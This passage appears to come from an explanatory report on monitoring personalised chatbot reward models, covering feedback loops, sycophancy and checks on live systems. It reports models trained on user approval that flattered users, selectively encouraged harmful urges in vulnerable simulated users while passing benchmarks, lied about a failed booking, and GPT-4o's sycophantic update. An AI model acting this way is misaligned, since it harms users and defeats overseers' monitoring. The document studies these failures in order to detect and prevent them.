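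Results for individual users need even more care because each user judges only a few pairs. If the two systems were equally good and each user judged ten pairs, about 17% of users would still prefer the global model's response at least seven times by chance. The split-half check described earlier can show whether personalisation really gives some users worse responses. If it does, those users should get the global model, even if the personalised model does better on average across users.

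## Monitoring a system that keeps learning from its users

An evaluation before launch uses a fixed set of comparisons. After launch, Hanne's history keeps growing, and the system influences what goes into it because she can only judge the responses it shows her. In T-POP, for example, Qu and colleagues refit the reward model after each choice and use it to help select the next pair of responses. An early mistake in the model therefore affects the later comparisons that could have corrected it.

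### How a wrong estimate survives

Suppose a simple system shows Hanne one reply per question, and she gives it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. She would approve of 90% of long replies, which have room for an explanation, and 70% of short ones. The first long reply happens to be poor and she rejects it, but she approves of the first short one. From then on, the system uses whichever length has the higher approval rate so far.

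| Ratings so far | Short replies approved | Estimate for short | Long replies approved | Estimate for long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 12 | 8 of 11 | 73% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 102 | 71 of 101 | 70% | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Hanne approved of the first short reply, so the estimate for short replies can never fall to zero and the system never tries a long reply again. The chance of such a start is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. After it, she gets about 20 fewer good replies in every hundred, yet the approval rate looks steady and the predictions for short replies keep getting more accurate.

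This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only that option's result. A greedy learner always picks the option that looks best. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the same kind of two-option failure and notes that a greedy learner can fail with substantial probability even if it starts with many samples of each option. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) gave the first general results on such failures, and *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that a greedy learner can get permanently stuck on a "decoy" even when it knows how the options are related. The risk is a little lower in real use, because some requests, such as one for a year's planting calendar, force the system to write a long reply.

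Showing two replies at a time doesn't solve the problem if both are short. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the weight on length grows with the square of the difference in length. A pair that differs by 10 words gives about 1/196 as much information as one that differs by 140. After 200 comparisons between replies that differ by only 10 words, the system's estimate of Hanne's taste in length is little more certain than before. But a developer who sets the amount of shrinkage by counting comparisons would trust her personal weights almost completely. The uncertainty formula from PReF avoids this error because it uses the actual feature differences.

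Collecting feedback is necessary but not enough. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if preferences can change, the number of errors grows in proportion to time for an agent that never uses feedback on its actions, while an agent that updates after its first error following each change makes only a few. The proof assumes that the feedback reveals the right action, but a thumbs-down on a short reply doesn't show that the user wanted a longer one, and a thumbs-up is even less informative.

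### When approval rewards agreement

Misjudging how much Hanne values agreement can do more harm than misjudging the length she prefers, which wastes some of her time. Suppose she writes that she will prune her plum tree in January. One reply praises the plan, and another says to wait until summer because winter cuts raise the risk of silver leaf disease. If she tends to prefer replies like the first, a model of her approval will learn to reward replies that confirm her mistakes. She then sees fewer corrections and has fewer chances to show that she values them.

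People seem to reward agreement, though only modestly on average. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points on a 10-point scale. With response length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. If that relationship is causal, sycophancy explains about one point of the fine-tuned models' four- to six-point lead over the off-the-shelf model. Specific, concrete content explains about two points of that lead.

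In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguish warranted agreement from sycophancy, which they define as agreeing when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They used a language model to grade responses in three public datasets of human choices. The model's judgements matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
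|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This is worrying for personalisation because Chatbot Arena's votes, like personal feedback, come from real users judging replies to their own prompts. The study doesn't report how the preference varies between people. An average gap of 10 points could mean that everyone likes agreement slightly or that a few people like it a lot. In the second case, a personalised reward model would reward flattery most for those few.

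### What training on approval has produced

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulation that a model can learn to single out such people. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users talked about harmful urges, such as drug use or violence. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The trained model used cues in the conversation about the user's character to encourage those 2% while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

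Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in that model. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training set, but it improved the benchmark scores. In another task, the chatbot had to deal with a failed ticket booking. Filtering the training data with a second language model stopped the chatbot from falsely telling users that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk them out of booking instead.

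Williams and colleagues expect separate models for each user to make these effects worse, but they didn't test this. They also used simulated users and designed some to be easy to exploit. Their model had to learn which users rewarded the behaviour, whereas a personalised model already has separate weights for each user. But eight heavily shrunk weights can't learn an elaborate strategy from ten clicks. The risk should grow as the user's history gets longer and the personal model more flexible.

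A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that user memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

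Ratings from many users shaped one model for everyone, so the episode is not a test of per-user reward models. OpenAI also didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The episode is more relevant as an example of how monitoring can miss sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model, but their approval could hardly have revealed that the model was seeking approval. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

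OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to add personalisation features that give users more control. A setting Hanne chooses herself is safer than a preference inferred from her approval, because she knows what she has asked for.

### What a personal profile adds

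Personal context can increase sycophancy even without training on the user's approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 language models on 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular invented person. They put different material before the same message and measured how often the model agreed when it shouldn't have.

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
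|---|---|
| Matching one-paragraph profile | +7.0 |
| Profile of a very different person | +0.3 |
| Long run of maths, science and coding questions | −1.5 |
| The same questions plus the matching profile | +2.4 |
| Long conversation with the matching person | +1.7 |
| Long conversation with a different person | +2.2 |
| Matching conversation plus the matching profile | +3.5 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). In the controls, long context alone slightly reduced it and the different person's profile had no statistically clear effect, so neither explains the increase. Without any added context, models also gave in more often to people who signalled that they didn't welcome disagreement (34% of the time) than to people who were open to it (14%). A history full of rejected corrections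 might send the same signal.

The profiles and messages were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in real use. The messages were also written to suit the matching person, and a matching profile may simply make the claim more believable. In a separate experiment, the researchers used a language-model judge to train a small Llama model. Instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that emphasised the opposite. The researchers had picked those values because they were likely to have this effect. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

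The best evidence on repeated use is less alarming, but it doesn't measure sycophancy. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot used either summaries of earlier conversations, answers to a survey, or no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent as the days passed, at about the same rate in all three groups. Neither kind of personalisation made them more likely to accept impossible suggestions.

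The number of personal details people shared rose faster with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, although they didn't report that their conversations were more intimate. This exploratory result matters for feedback loops because it suggests that a system with memory may also collect users' history faster. The chatbots were personalised through prompts and used for five days, so the result can't show what a reward model trained on months of approval would do.

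### Checks on a live system

The most useful check is to occasionally show users an unpersonalised alternative. For one question in 20, say, Hanne could see the global model's choice next to the personalised one, in random order. In the thumbs-up example, trying a long reply once every 20 questions would give about five more ratings in 100 questions. On average, 4.5 of those would be approved, raising the estimate for long replies to about 75%, above the 70% for short ones. The side-by-side comparisons also measure whether personalisation still helps. If 1,000 users each make one a month, they will produce more than the 780 judgements needed to detect a 55% win rate.

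Simulations support continued exploration, though not this exact design. *PEARL* tests a method that adds a bonus for uncertain responses and makes the bonus larger for users whose recent ratings it predicted badly. After pretraining on PRISM, the researchers inverted all the ratings of half the users. The method then averaged a rating of 0.641, compared with 0.601 for a greedy system and 0.542 for random choice. When preferences were stable, exploring lowered the average rating only slightly, from 0.684 to 0.681. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), a bandit component also helped an agent readapt after the researchers redrew every simulated user's preferences halfway through.

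Exploration that depends on prediction errors would still miss Hanne's original problem. If the system predicts her ratings of short replies well, the bonus shrinks towards zero and long replies stay untested. Showing alternatives at a small fixed rate is therefore safer, at least for features that the history hardly covers.

Asking users the same questions again can show whether their tastes have changed. With a 20% error rate, people repeat 68% of their choices if their preferences stay the same and 32% if those preferences reverse. If agreement across many users falls to 60% after six months, about 22% of the preferences have probably reversed. Researchers have used repeated questions to measure noise, but using them to monitor drift in a live personalised system is only a reasonable extension of that work.

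Giving old labels less weight is harder to get right. In the *PEARL* experiments, a sliding window that discarded old data reached only 0.560 at best, barely above random choice. That test was harsh, because the largest window held 1,000 interactions for 1,500 users, probably less than one per person. Removing confidence only along the features involved in a surprising error worked better, adding 2.5 points. But the researchers inverted users' ratings completely, so this doesn't show how well the method works when only one taste changes.

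Fast ageing also hurts people who give little feedback. If a label loses half its weight every three months, someone who makes ten evenly spaced comparisons a month never has the equivalent of more than about 44 fresh ones, and someone who makes one a month never has more than five. Real tastes may not change that quickly. When Kirk and colleagues showed people their own two-year-old descriptions of how a chatbot should behave, 92% agreed that these still applied. People may be too ready to endorse their own words, and 47% chose to edit them, but most edits were small. Slow ageing, with a faster update when repeats or errors suggest that tastes have changed, seems sensible but has not been tested directly.

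Developers should also limit what the system may personalise. Length, order and vocabulary are reasonable choices, but whether to correct a false claim should not vary by user. In a factorised model, the developer can fix the weight on agreement at the same value for everyone. This won't catch agreement that is mixed into another feature, such as warmth, so a shared accuracy check should remove inaccurate responses before the personal reward ranks the rest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for correction, but they didn't test this. Developers could regularly present the system with false claims, with and without real users' histories, and compare how often it agrees. Real histories matter because general benchmarks did not detect the targeted behaviour in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

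When the evidence for a user's personal weights is weak, the system should return to the global model. Shrinkage does this gradually, and the offline results on PRISM support it, but nobody seems to have tested a rule for switching back in live use. The decision to switch should depend on the side-by-side comparisons, since approval of personalised replies alone can't show that the global model would have done worse. Switching back removes only what the user's own history added, so if the global model has learned to flatter people, as GPT-4o did, it will still tell Hanne that January is a good time to prune her plum tree.
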